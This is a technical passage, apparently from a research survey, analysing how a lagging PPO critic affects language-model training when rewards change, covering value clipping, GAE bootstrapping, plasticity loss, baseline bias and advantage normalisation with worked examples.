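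Treating $\epsilon_v$ as a firm cap on how far the critic moves per update gives a worst case. Yang and colleagues use $\epsilon_v=0.2$. With $\eta=0.1$, an uncapped critic would move by more than 0.2 only if its error exceeded 2, which cannot happen when rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1. But if a retrained reward model lowered every score by 10 points, the capped critic would reduce its error by 0.2 per update for 40 updates, until the error was 2, and then need 7 more updates to reach 1. Removing 90% of the error would therefore take 47 updates, compared with 22 without the cap. The cap is in units of reward, so a cap that is harmless on one reward scale can double the recovery time on another.

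The evidence on whether clipping helps is mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained over 250,000 agents to compare design choices and found that clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, a 2020 study of PPO agents that learn separately while playing as a team, found that clipping improved performance on some maps, and suggests that it may help only when the critic's estimates are very noisy.

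For language models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that training converged with value clipping and reward scaling together, but that value clipping conflicted with normalising and clipping the advantages. Its final recipe keeps value clipping. None of these comparisons changed the reward function partway through, so they only show how clipping affects training with a fixed reward function. The formula implies that value clipping slows the critic's recovery after a large jump, but no one seems to have measured this.

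### Old predictions inside new targets

So far the critic's targets have switched to the new rewards immediately. This is true only if the targets consist of observed rewards. With the other common choice, the GAE estimate plus the critic's earlier prediction, the target for token $t$ works out (at $\gamma=1$, with a single reward at the end) as

$$\hat V_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

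The weights sum to 1. At $\lambda=1$ the sum disappears and the target is simply $R$, so the first batch after a change has fully up-to-date targets. At $\lambda=0.95$, old predictions make up 99.4% of the weight in the target for a token 100 places from the end. If those predictions are all too high by the same amount, the target is too high by nearly as much, and even a critic that fitted it perfectly would barely improve at that token.

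The correction spreads backward from the end of the response. In the first update, only the last few dozen tokens get targets that noticeably reflect the new reward. The improved predictions for those tokens then enter the targets of earlier tokens in the next update. If the critic fitted every target perfectly but learned about each position separately, the correction would move back by about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens per update, or 20 at $\lambda=0.95$. Halving the error at the start of a 1,000-token response would take this critic about 50 updates, compared with one if its targets were made only of observed rewards.

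Real critics share parameters across positions, so what they learn near the end of a response also changes their predictions near the start. A uniform shift in reward level should therefore spread much faster than this. The delay is worse when the reward change depends on the content of the response, because the critic then has to learn separately which early states lead to the new rewards.

Basnet describes a feedback loop that can follow, in which outdated values distort the advantages, which then push the policy into states the critic has seen less often and where its predictions are worse. Su and colleagues limit their guarantee to targets made of observed rewards, and note that bootstrapped targets would need an extra bound on their error.

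The critic and the policy can use different values of $\lambda$. Some recipes, called decoupled GAE, set it to 1 only for the critic. Yang and colleagues use 1 for both, so their critic's lag would come only from how fast it learns.

### Plasticity loss

The rate $\eta$ may also fall during a long run. Neural networks trained for a long time, especially on changing data, can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call plasticity loss. A critic is an obvious candidate for this because its targets keep changing.

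In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) looked for this in PPO agents trained on six Atari games and four simulated robotics tasks. They took copies of the networks saved at different points in training, trained each copy for a fixed number of steps to fit the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and measured the remaining error. The error was larger for later copies of both the critic and the policy. In the model above, a critic late in the run would have a smaller $\eta$ than the same critic early on.

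In their experiments, though, the policy network was the main cause of collapse, not the critic. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robotics tasks. Most of the policy network's units stopped responding to the input, until it chose actions in nearly the same way in every state. In most environments, the critic's internal features deteriorated only after the policy's performance had begun to fall. The exception was Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, where the critic's features collapsed first. This case may be relevant to language models that get one reward per response, because they also learn from sparse rewards.

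Making more passes over each batch is an easy way to raise $\eta$, because the critic fits new rewards sooner. But in Moalla and colleagues' experiments, the extra passes also sped up the decline of the policy network, which trained for the same number of passes. Resetting Adam's gradient statistics after every batch slowed the decline on Atari but did not prevent collapse.

These agents used small networks that started from random weights and had no normalisation layers. A language-model critic is a large pretrained transformer with normalisation layers, and Moalla and colleagues list transformers among the cases they did not test.

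The closest evidence for transformers comes from pretraining. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language outside the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest slowed right after the first cycle, while an 83-million-parameter model kept improving until the seventh. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the effect does not require abrupt changes in the data.

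Their fitted curve puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even if every response in the *EasyPPO* coding runs reached the 32,768-token limit, 300 updates would involve only about 5 billion tokens, as much as a single language in a single cycle. The volume of data alone is therefore unlikely to make a large critic lose plasticity during a short PPO run. The comparison is rough, because predicting noisy rewards is a different task from predicting text, and a critic that starts from a pretrained model inherits any plasticity loss from its earlier training.

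Earlier training can affect how well the policy learns. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that language models often improved little in reinforcement learning if they had first had too much supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example responses. The paper does not study critics.

The available measurements for language-model critics are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested how well a standard critic predicted rises and falls in the chance of success, and its accuracy fell from 50.34% to 45.91% during PPO training. The drop could reflect plasticity loss, but the critic was no better than guessing at the start, and the policy it was evaluating was also changing. A cleaner test would train copies of a critic from early and late in a PPO run on the same new rewards, with the same frozen policy, and compare how fast their errors fall.

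## What a stale baseline does to the policy update

While the critic catches up, PPO keeps updating the policy with advantages based on outdated predictions. The harm depends mainly on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, an error in the critic makes the update noisier without changing its average direction. At lower values, the error can make the average update point in the wrong direction.

### Why the average update stays correct at λ = 1

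At $\lambda=1$ the advantage of token $a_t$ is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, so the critic contributes $-V_\phi(s_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ to the gradient. Averaged over the tokens that the policy might choose in a state $s$, this contribution is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,V_\phi(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=V_\phi(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=V_\phi(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

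The prediction factors out of the sum because it is the same whichever token the policy chooses. The remaining sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others by the same total. This holds however inaccurate $V_\phi$ is, so a critic stuck at 0.9 gives the same expected gradient as one that correctly predicts 0.4. Schulman and colleagues prove a more general version in their GAE paper, in which the baseline may depend on everything that came before the token.

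The result is exact under three conditions. The critic must not have trained on the responses it is evaluating, which PPO ensures by computing advantages before updating the critic. The responses must come from the current policy, which is true on the first pass over a batch. The loss must sum the token terms or divide them all by the same constant.

Many implementations instead divide each response's loss by its length $T$, which depends on the tokens the policy chose. A critic that is too high by $c$ at every token then has the same average effect as an extra reward of $-c/T$, which penalises longer responses less. A stale critic therefore pushes the policy toward longer responses after rewards fall and shorter ones after they rise, even at $\lambda=1$. The derivations below assume the loss is not divided by length.

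### The cost in noise

Suppose the critic predicts one number for each prompt, and for one prompt that number is $V+c$, where $V$ is the correct expected reward. Let $S$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a whole response. Each response then contributes $(R-V-c)S$ to the update, with an expected squared size of

$$\mathbb E\left[(R-V-c)^2\|S\|^2\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[(R-V)^2\|S\|^2\right]}_{\text{noise with a correct critic}}+\underbrace{c^2\,\mathbb E\|S\|^2}_{\text{cost of the error}}-\underbrace{2c\,\mathbb E\left[(R-V)\|S\|^2\right]}_{\text{cross term}}$$

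The average gradient is the same for every $c$, so anything $c$ adds to the formula is variance. The cross term vanishes if $\|S\|^2$ is uncorrelated with the reward, which for rewards of 0 and 1 means that successes and failures have the same average $\|S\|^2$. The formula is exact, but if we drop the cross term as an approximation, the added variance is proportional to $c^2$.

Take a prompt whose success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while the critic still predicts 0.9.

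| | Correct critic (0.4) | Stale critic (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a success | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Advantage of a failure | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Mean advantage | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean squared advantage | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Share of the expected gradient from successes | 60% | 10% |

The stale baseline adds $c^2 = 0.25$ to the mean squared advantage. Since the ordinary noise is 0.24, the update needs about twice as many responses to be equally precise. The expected gradient stays the same because raising the probability of successes has the same effect, on average, as lowering the probability of failures. With the stale critic, though, the policy learns almost entirely from its failures.

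A rise in the success rate can increase the mean squared advantage by a larger factor. If the rate goes from 0.4 to 0.9 while the critic still predicts 0.4, the error again adds 0.25. With a correct critic, the mean squared advantage would be only 0.09, so the total of 0.34 is nearly four times as large.

The extra noise fades faster than the error that causes it because it depends on the square of that error. If the critic removes a tenth of its error at each update and the target stays at 0.4, the extra noise halves about every three updates. Over the whole recovery, it totals about 1.3, as much as the ordinary noise from five or six updates.

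These figures change if failures and successes have different average squared gradients. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that a response's squared gradient tends to grow with its length and with the number of unlikely tokens in it. In the paper's runs, the tokens in failures were less likely than those in successes. The stale critic in the example multiplies the noise by 2.9 if failures have twice the average squared gradient of successes, and by 1.3 if they have half.

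The variance of the advantages, a common measure of the harm from a bad critic, ignores a constant error. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) splits this variance at $\lambda=1$ into sampling noise plus the variance of the critic's errors. It then uses explained variance, which also ignores a constant error, to decide whether to subtract the critic's prediction or the mean reward of a batch of responses. In the example, the variance of the advantages is 0.24 with either critic, but the noise in the gradient depends on the mean square of the advantages, which includes the offset.

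Pan and colleagues also tested critic noise directly by training a language model to play FrozenLake, a grid game, and adding random noise to the outputs of a critic that had already converged. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew, and collapsed when the noise's standard deviation reached 10, compared with an average state value of about 0.5 in magnitude. This shows that critic errors can harm the policy by themselves, although random noise behaves differently from an error that always has the same sign.

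Because Adam rescales the gradients, the extra noise mostly makes the direction of each step less accurate rather than making the step longer. Wei and colleagues compare gradient estimates by direction for the same reason.

### Predictions that are too high or too low

If the cross term is zero, a critic that is 0.5 too high adds as much variance as one that is 0.5 too low, but the two can still lead to different learning. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on a problem with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. It compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, using the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how the parameters affect the action probabilities.

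With the low baseline, the policy quickly became almost certain of one action, which in some of the 15 runs was the action worth 0.7. A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive weight, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries. With the high baseline, most sampled actions get a negative weight, which keeps the policy trying alternatives. Every run with the high baseline ended at the best action, though some may have taken longer.

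The unbiasedness proof still holds here because it concerns the average of a single update. But each update also changes which actions the policy samples next, so a run of unlucky samples can lead to a poor policy that later updates, on average, no longer correct. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) follows up on the suggestion that preventing this early commitment to a poor policy may matter more than reducing variance.

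For a stale critic, this suggests that a fall in rewards makes the policy slower to settle on an action, and a rise makes it settle too early. This is a heuristic extrapolation from problems with a few actions. In one such problem, with two actions worth 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues show that any fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1 still leads to the better action, because sampling either action then makes the better one more likely.

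Reward models can produce much larger errors. In the earlier example, responses scored 10 or 11 and the correct baseline was 10.5. If a retrained reward model scores the same responses 8 or 9, the stale critic gives them advantages of −2.5 and −1.5. The update pushes down the probability of every sampled response, though less for the better ones. If half the responses are of each kind, the mean squared advantage rises from 0.25 to 4.25.

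When the policy lowers the probability of everything it sampled, that probability has to go elsewhere. Over many batches, the effects of a baseline error cancel, but one batch contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Decugis and colleagues work out what happens to tokens that do not appear in the batch. The gradient for such a token's logit, the score that determines its probability, is

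$$-\Big(\sum_i \hat A_i\Big)\,\pi_j$$

where $\pi_j$ is the token's current probability and the sum covers the sampled tokens' advantages. If most advantages are negative, unsampled tokens become more likely.

With plain gradient steps the effect is negligible, because $\pi_j$ is tiny for most tokens. But Adam rescales gradients, so a tiny but consistent gradient can move a parameter as far as a large one. Decugis and colleagues prove that all unsampled tokens then move together. The proof is for a simplified Adam that uses only the gradient's sign and a model whose unlikely tokens are unrelated to the context. For Adam itself, the argument is heuristic.

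They did not train a critic, but they predict that a critic that overestimates success rates would make the policy more random, and one that underestimates them would make it collapse onto a few responses. Some of their runs had a similar lasting bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, which, apart from scale, is the same as using rewards of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of 0.5. The average success rate was about 0.3, so the baseline was mostly too high. A single direction made up about 81% of the change to the model's output layer, compared with 62% for Dr. GRPO. In the biased runs, more than 99.9% of the tokens in the vocabulary had the same sign in that direction.

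Decugis and colleagues multiplied the failures' advantages by a constant to study the balance between successes and failures separately. Doubling them for the whole run lowered the chance of solving a programming problem within 100 attempts only from 62.5% to 60.5%. The stale critic in the 0.9-to-0.4 example tilts the update towards failures much more strongly, with a total upward weight that is 7% of the total downward weight, compared with 50% in their experiment. But a stale critic's bias shrinks as the critic learns, and their experiment does not show how much damage a short, strong bias would do.

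### Clipping and repeated passes

After the first pass over a batch, the responses come from a slightly older policy. This does not by itself make the baseline matter, because PPO multiplies each advantage by the probability ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. The old probability cancels, so the baseline's contribution again averages to zero:

$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,V_\phi(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

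Clipping breaks the cancellation, because PPO's limit on each token depends on the sign of its advantage. For example, if a prompt has one-token answers and the policy initially chooses the right answer 40% of the time, then with $\epsilon=0.2$, right answers stop contributing to the gradient once their probability reaches 0.48. Wrong answers stop contributing once their probability falls from 0.6 to 0.48, when the right answer's probability is 0.52.

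Until the right answer's probability reaches 0.48, the average gradient is the same whether the critic predicts 0.4 or 0.9. Between 0.48 and 0.52, only the wrong answers contribute, and their average push towards the right answer is 0.4 with the correct critic and 0.9 with the stale one. If the success rate had fallen to 0.6 instead, the wrong answers would have reached their limit first. Only the right answers would then have contributed, with an average push of 0.4 with the correct critic and 0.1 with the stale one. A stale critic can strengthen or weaken the updates in later passes, depending on the success rate.

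Clipping can also reverse the direction of the update. In the reward-model example, both the better and the worse response have negative advantages. PPO stops lowering the probability of such a response once it has dropped by 20%, but keeps lowering it no matter how far it has risen. Once the worse response reaches the 20% limit, only the better response contributes a gradient, which lowers the better response's probability. The calculations for these small cases are exact. In language-model training, the effect is probably small when clipping is rare, as in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs.

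The effect on the policy's randomness is harder to predict. *BAPO* (2025) reports experiments that changed the two clipping limits separately. Loosening the lower limit let more unlikely tokens with negative advantages into the update, which hurt performance and made the policy lose randomness faster. This seems to conflict with Decugis and colleagues' prediction that negative advantages increase randomness. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of an already unlikely token shifts that probability mainly to likely tokens, while lowering the probability of a likely token spreads it more widely. A stale critic whose value estimates are too high lowers the probability of both kinds of token.

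Some methods reuse old responses without the probability ratio, and there the baseline matters even without clipping. If an older policy $\mu$ wrote the responses, raising the baseline by $c$ changes the expected update by

$$-c\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from $\mu$. A baseline that is too high pushes the policy away from its old responses, and one that is too low pulls it toward them. This effect is zero while the two policies are identical and usually grows as they separate.

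*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets deliberately lowering the baseline as adding this kind of imitation. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that a low enough baseline stabilises training on old responses but discards the information in negative rewards. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) concludes that the baseline cannot be chosen freely when the responses come from another policy. Asynchronous PPO systems that limit the ratio only partly correct for the difference between policies, so stale critics may bias them more as the responses get older.

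### Level shifts when λ is below 1

With bootstrapping, the advantage of a token depends on the critic's errors at later tokens as well. Let $e_t=V_\phi(s_t)-V_k(s_t)$ be the critic's error at token $t$. With $\gamma=1$, the resulting error in the GAE advantage is

$$\Delta\hat A_t=-e_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{j-1}e_{t+j}$$

The term $-e_t$ depends only on the state before the token, so it averages out as before. The sum contains errors in later states that the token helps bring about, and these generally do not average out. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that any value function can be used at $\lambda=0.95$ without adding bias. Its derivation correctly drops the prediction at the current token, but the later predictions remain. The proof by Schulman and colleagues does not cover those predictions, because it applies only to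 baselines that depend on what came before the token. Schulman and colleagues also note that an inaccurate critic biases the gradient when $\lambda<1$.

If the critic is too high by the same amount $c$ at every token, the constant cancels in every TD error except the last, and the formula becomes

$$\Delta\hat A_t=-c\,\lambda^{T-t}$$

At $\lambda=0.95$, the error is $-c$ at the last token, about half that size 14 tokens earlier, and less than 1% of that size 100 tokens from the end. Over a 1,000-token response, the errors add up to about $-20c$, compared with $-1{,}000c$ at $\lambda=1$. Bootstrapping therefore protects most tokens from a uniform level shift.

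The error that remains can bias the length of responses. $T$ depends on when the policy chooses to stop, so $\lambda^{T-t}$ is not a function of the state alone. Suppose the policy can either end its response now or write 20 more tokens, and the reward is the same either way. If $\lambda=0.95$ and the critic is too high by 0.5, the error in the advantage is −0.5 for stopping but only $-0.5\times0.95^{20}$, or about −0.18, for continuing. The policy learns to continue, although continuing does not increase the reward. If the critic were too low by 0.5, the policy would learn to stop. At $\lambda=1$ both errors would be −0.5, so the error would favor neither choice.

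*Cliff* (2026) notes that a model's response length depends on the probability it gives to stopping at each position, so repeated small changes to those probabilities could add up. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares average losses and reaches a compatible result: with $\lambda<1$, PPO favours shorter responses when rewards are positive and longer ones when they are negative. If a critic predicted zero, its predictions would be too low in the first case and too high in the second. Errors that vary with token position can also affect length, and Yuan and colleagues attribute a collapse in response length to one such error.

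For a uniform level shift, the error formula and the direction of the push in the example are exact. How much longer or shorter responses become has to be measured experimentally, because the critic is learning at the same time and the true reward may itself depend on length.

### Ranking shifts when λ is below 1

After a ranking shift, the differences between old predictions are wrong. Schulman and colleagues show that GAE is equivalent to rewarding the policy at each token by the change in the critic's prediction plus any actual reward, and discounting later rewards by $\lambda$. An early token in a long response therefore gets its advantage mostly from how much it raised the critic's prediction. If the critic is stale, that prediction still reflects the old objective.

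Suppose the policy starts each solution with method X or method Y, choosing each half the time. Under the old reward, X succeeds 80% of the time and Y 20%. A new grader reverses these rates. The critic still predicts 0.5 before the choice, which remains correct on average. After the choice, it still predicts 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y until the response ends 200 tokens later.

At $\lambda=1$, the average advantage of choosing X is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$, so the policy correctly moves towards Y. With bootstrapping, choosing X immediately earns +0.3, the rise in the old prediction. The average correction of −0.6 arrives only at the end, and GAE multiplies it by $\lambda^{200}$:

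$$\mathbb E[\hat A_X]=0.3-0.6\,\lambda^{200}$$

| Setting | Weight of the final correction | Average advantage of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1 | −0.30 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 1.5 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.13 | +0.22 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | 0.08 | +0.25 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.00003 | +0.30 |

The sign is wrong whenever the final correction has a weight below one half. At $\lambda=0.95$, this happens for choices made 14 or more tokens before the end. Setting $\alpha=1.5$, as Wei and colleagues did for some of their models, almost exactly cancels the signal. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best trade-off, while $\lambda=1$ improved more slowly and a fixed $\lambda=0.99$ fitted the training problems fastest but did worse on new ones. The reward did not change during those runs. After a ranking shift like this one, $\alpha=0.4$ would at first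 make the policy choose the wrong method more often.

The advantage has the opposite sign on the last tokens of the same response. It averages −0.6 on the final token of a solution that used X, so the update makes the policy less likely to finish a solution this way, even though it becomes more likely to start one this way.

This error is a bias, so sampling more responses does not remove it. Wei and colleagues split the expected squared error of a gradient estimate into a squared bias and a variance divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch roughly makes up for the stale critic in the 0.9-to-0.4 example at $\lambda=1$. In the example of X and Y at $\lambda=0.95$, it only reduces the variance of an estimate that still points in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues also found that estimated gradients agreed less with true gradients under heavy bootstrapping in their control tasks.

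The bias lasts until the critic learns the new ranking. If the critic trains on observed rewards and removes a tenth of its error per update, its predictions for X and Y cross after about seven updates. Until then, at $\lambda=0.95$, each update makes X more likely on average. With bootstrapped critic targets, the crossing could take much longer, because new rewards take time to affect predictions at the early tokens. The advantages in the table follow exactly from the stated success rates and predictions, but the estimate of seven updates relies on the simplifying assumption that the critic's error shrinks at a constant rate.

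A scale shift does less harm to early tokens. If all rewards halve, the old predictions rise and fall at the right places but by twice the correct amount. The early advantages have the right sign but the wrong size, while tokens near the end also get an offset like the one from a level shift.

### Normalising advantages over the batch

At $\lambda=1$, normalising the advantages over the batch exactly removes a critic error that is the same for every token. If the critic is too high by $c$ everywhere, every advantage falls by $c$ and so does their mean, while the standard deviation is unchanged. When every prompt's success rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, the normalised advantages are +1.22 for successes and −0.82 for failures, the same as with a correct critic.

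If the offset differs between prompts, normalising removes only its average. Suppose half the responses in a batch are for prompt A, whose success rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, and half are for prompt B, whose success rate has stayed at 0.4. The critic's estimate is 0.5 too high on A and correct on B.

| Advantage | A: success | A: failure | B: success | B: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalising | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
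| After subtracting the mean (−0.25) | +0.35 | −0.65 | +0.85 | −0.15 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation (0.55) | +0.64 | −1.18 | +1.55 | −0.27 |
| With a correct critic, normalised | +1.22 | −0.82 | +1.22 | −0.82 |

Subtracting the batch mean reduces the error in A's baseline from 0.5 too high to 0.25 too high, but it makes B's baseline, which had been correct, 0.25 too low. Overall this helps, because the average squared offset falls from 0.125 to 0.0625. In general, subtracting the mean reduces the average squared offset to the variance of the offsets across the batch. The remaining offsets mainly add noise, because within each prompt they do not depend on the response, except that each response slightly affects the batch's mean and standard deviation.

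When advantages are normalised across a batch, large critic errors on a few prompts can affect all the others. Suppose that responses to each prompt normally score half a point above or below the critic's prediction, equally often. A retrained reward model then lowers all scores by 10 on one prompt in ten. The mean advantage becomes −1, and the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 3. On the unaffected prompts, the better responses now have a normalised advantage of about +0.5 and the worse ones about +0.16, instead of the +1 and −1 that a correct critic would give. The update therefore raises the probability of both better and worse responses on nine prompts out of ten, and lowers it for both on the tenth.

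Normalising is also much less effective against a level shift when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the error is concentrated at the end of each response. At $\lambda=0.95$ in a batch of 1,000-token responses, a critic that overestimates values by $c$ shifts the mean advantage by only $-0.02c$. Subtracting that mean leaves an error of $-0.98c$ on the last token and adds $0.02c$ to nearly all the others, so the push towards longer responses remains.

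## Does a stale critic deepen the dip and slow recovery?

A stale critic can make PPO's updates noisier or point them in the wrong direction, but we can't infer from this how much reward the policy loses. No published experiment seems to have changed the rewards partway through training under both PPO and GRPO and then compared the dips. The evidence that a stale critic deepens the dip and slows recovery comes from calculations and from experiments on related problems, and it is stronger for PPO with bootstrapping than for PPO at $\lambda=1$.

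### The two parts of a dip

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy at the moment the rewards change and $\pi_k$ the policy $k$ updates later. Let $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ be a policy's mean reward under the old and new reward functions. The depth of the dip is then the sum of two falls:

$$J_{\text{old}}(\pi_0)-\min_{k\ge 0}J_{\text{new}}(\pi_k)=\underbrace{J_{\text{old}}(\pi_0)-J_{\text{new}}(\pi_0)}_{\text{immediate fall}}+\underbrace{J_{\text{new}}(\pi_0)-\min_{k\ge 0}J_{\text{new}}(\pi_k)}_{\text{later fall}}$$

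A stale critic can affect only the recovery and any fall in mean reward after updates begin. The immediate fall happens before any update, so it depends only on the policy and the two reward functions. If a stricter grader cuts a policy's success rate from 0.9 to 0.4, the mean reward falls by 0.5 under PPO, under GRPO, or with no training. If the next few updates lower the success rate to 0.37 before it starts to rise, the later fall is 0.03.

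The immediate fall in reward is the same for PPO and GRPO only if both start from the same policy. Runs trained separately before the change will have learned different policies. If the PPO run relied more on a loophole that the new grader closes, its immediate fall would be larger, but the stale critic would not be the cause.

Recovery time depends on which reward level counts as recovered. If a retrained reward model scores every response 10 points lower, the mean reward may never return to its old level, even though the responses are as good as before. A fairer target is $J_{\text{new}}(\pi_0)$, the old policy's score under the new rewards, or a point between that score and the level where training eventually settles. The comparison should also leave out any penalty for drifting from the reference model, because usually only PPO counts it as part of the reward.

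### From a lagging critic to lost reward

The claim that a stale critic deepens the dip and slows recovery assumes that the critic lags, that the lag makes the updates worse, and that the worse updates lower the reward or delay its return. A critic trained only on old rewards must lag when the expected reward changes, although no one seems to have measured how long the lag lasts in a large language model. The effect on the average update follows from the formulas in the previous section. The amount of reward lost also depends on the policy's step size, the optimiser and the task.

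A simple model gives a sense of scale. In the earlier example of methods X and Y, which the policy at first chooses equally often, a new grader reverses success rates of 80% and 20%. Suppose that PPO uses $\lambda=0.95$, that the choice comes long before the end of the response, and that the critic removes a tenth of its error at each update. After $k$ updates, the average advantage of choosing X minus that of choosing Y is

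$$-0.6+1.2\times0.9^k$$

With a correct critic, the difference would be −0.6 from the start. With the stale one, it is positive for the first seven updates, so the policy moves towards the worse method. If those updates raise the share of solutions that use X from 50% to 60%, the mean reward drops from 0.5 to 0.44. Later updates reverse this, and after about 17 updates in total the policy is back where it began. It then learns normally but stays about 20 updates behind a policy whose critic was correct all along. For an exact reversal like this, the delay is $2/\eta$ updates, where $\eta$ is the share of its error that the critic removes per update.

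At $\lambda=1$, the same critic would only add noise. A short delay would still be possible, and an unlucky batch could lower the reward, but the critic would not systematically push the policy in the wrong direction.

The model leaves out sampling noise and assumes that the policy moves in proportion to the advantages, which Adam does not guarantee. It shows that a stale critic can cause a later fall, but the size of that fall in a real run has to be measured.

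### Training runs with changing rewards

The closest PPO experiment is the iterated RLHF study by Wolf and colleagues. Policies that restarted in every round did well, but policies carried over from the previous round did not recover. The policy had 410 million parameters, and nearly every configuration had eight seeds.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round. The average result improved steadily over the rounds, but the seeds that had exploited the reward model most heavily did not recover. Throughout, the policy's starting point made a large difference to recovery with PPO. The experiments compared ways of combining preference data, combining reward models and initialising the policy. They did not include GRPO or compare a stale critic with a refitted one, so they cannot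 show how much the critic contributed.

GRPO has no critic, so GRPO runs with scheduled rewards offer a comparison. *MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to draw a box around a lesion or a body part in a medical image. It measured each box's overlap with the correct box as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box earned a reward of 1 if its overlap reached a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.8 during training.

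Each increase in the overlap threshold immediately lowers the mean reward if any boxes fall between the old and new thresholds. If 80% of boxes reach an overlap of 0.3 and 60% reach 0.45, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.45 cuts the mean reward by 0.2. GRPO runs therefore dip too. The paper plots reward curves but gives no numbers for the depth of the dips or the time to recover.

Its final accuracies do show that the timing of threshold changes matters without a critic. The adaptive schedule raised the threshold only when, over the last 30 steps, the mean reward was high enough, the rewards were steady, and the average overlap exceeded the current threshold by a margin. The researchers compared it with three schedules that kept the same step size and requirements throughout. The table gives the share of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 on a set of skin images.

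| Schedule | Increase in threshold | Mean reward required first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.15, falling to 0.05 | 0.80, falling to 0.55 | 94.96% |
| Conservative | 0.05 | 0.80 | 87.92% |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.70 | 83.92% |
| Aggressive | 0.15 | 0.60 | 71.54% |

The aggressive schedule scored 23 points below the adaptive one. MedLoc-R1 evaluated its models at training step 1,000, so the gap could reflect slow recovery or lasting damage. In another test, which raised the threshold by the same amount each time, increases of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 gave accuracies of 76.29%, 79.64% and 77.13%, so larger increases were not always worse. Raising the threshold too early may do more harm than raising it by too much at once.

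GRPO can also recover slowly from such a change, but for a different reason. If only 10% of a policy's boxes reach the new threshold, all eight boxes in a group fail 43% of the time, and those groups contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The adaptive schedule was meant to avoid this. With the same 3-billion-parameter model, keeping the threshold at 0.5 for the whole run produced an accuracy of only 64.65%, lower than in the runs with changing rewards.

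Changing the prompts has similar effects. *sGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on progressively harder questions, in phases with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. Mean reward peaked at 0.72 in the easiest phase and 0.45 in the middle one. In the hardest phase, it started at 0.27, rose to 0.40 and ended at 0.26. The drops between phases are largely immediate falls, because they came when the questions got harder. The decline within the last phase looks more like a later fall, but its questions may have varied in difficulty, and the group size had also changed.

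Training on harder questions can still improve accuracy. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), GRPO with staged difficulty beat standard GRPO's best test accuracy by 0.99, 1.21 and 2.20 percentage points in three seeds. The comparison uses selected checkpoints, so it does not show what happened just after each change in difficulty.

A policy trained with a learned critic can also perform well after the reward changes. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) used the actor-critic algorithms SAC and TD3 to train simulated robots on a basic reward, then added more reward terms later. In one test with SAC, the change began after 250,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps, and the new terms were phased in over 100,000 steps. At least one of these schedules clearly outperformed training on the full reward from the start. SAC trains its policy to choose actions that its critic rates highly, so it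 relies on the critic more directly than PPO at $\lambda=1$ does. But the scores are averages over the last 50,000 steps, by which time the critic had probably adapted, and a gradual change gives the critic more time to adapt than a sudden one.

### Reward collapse from a badly fitted critic

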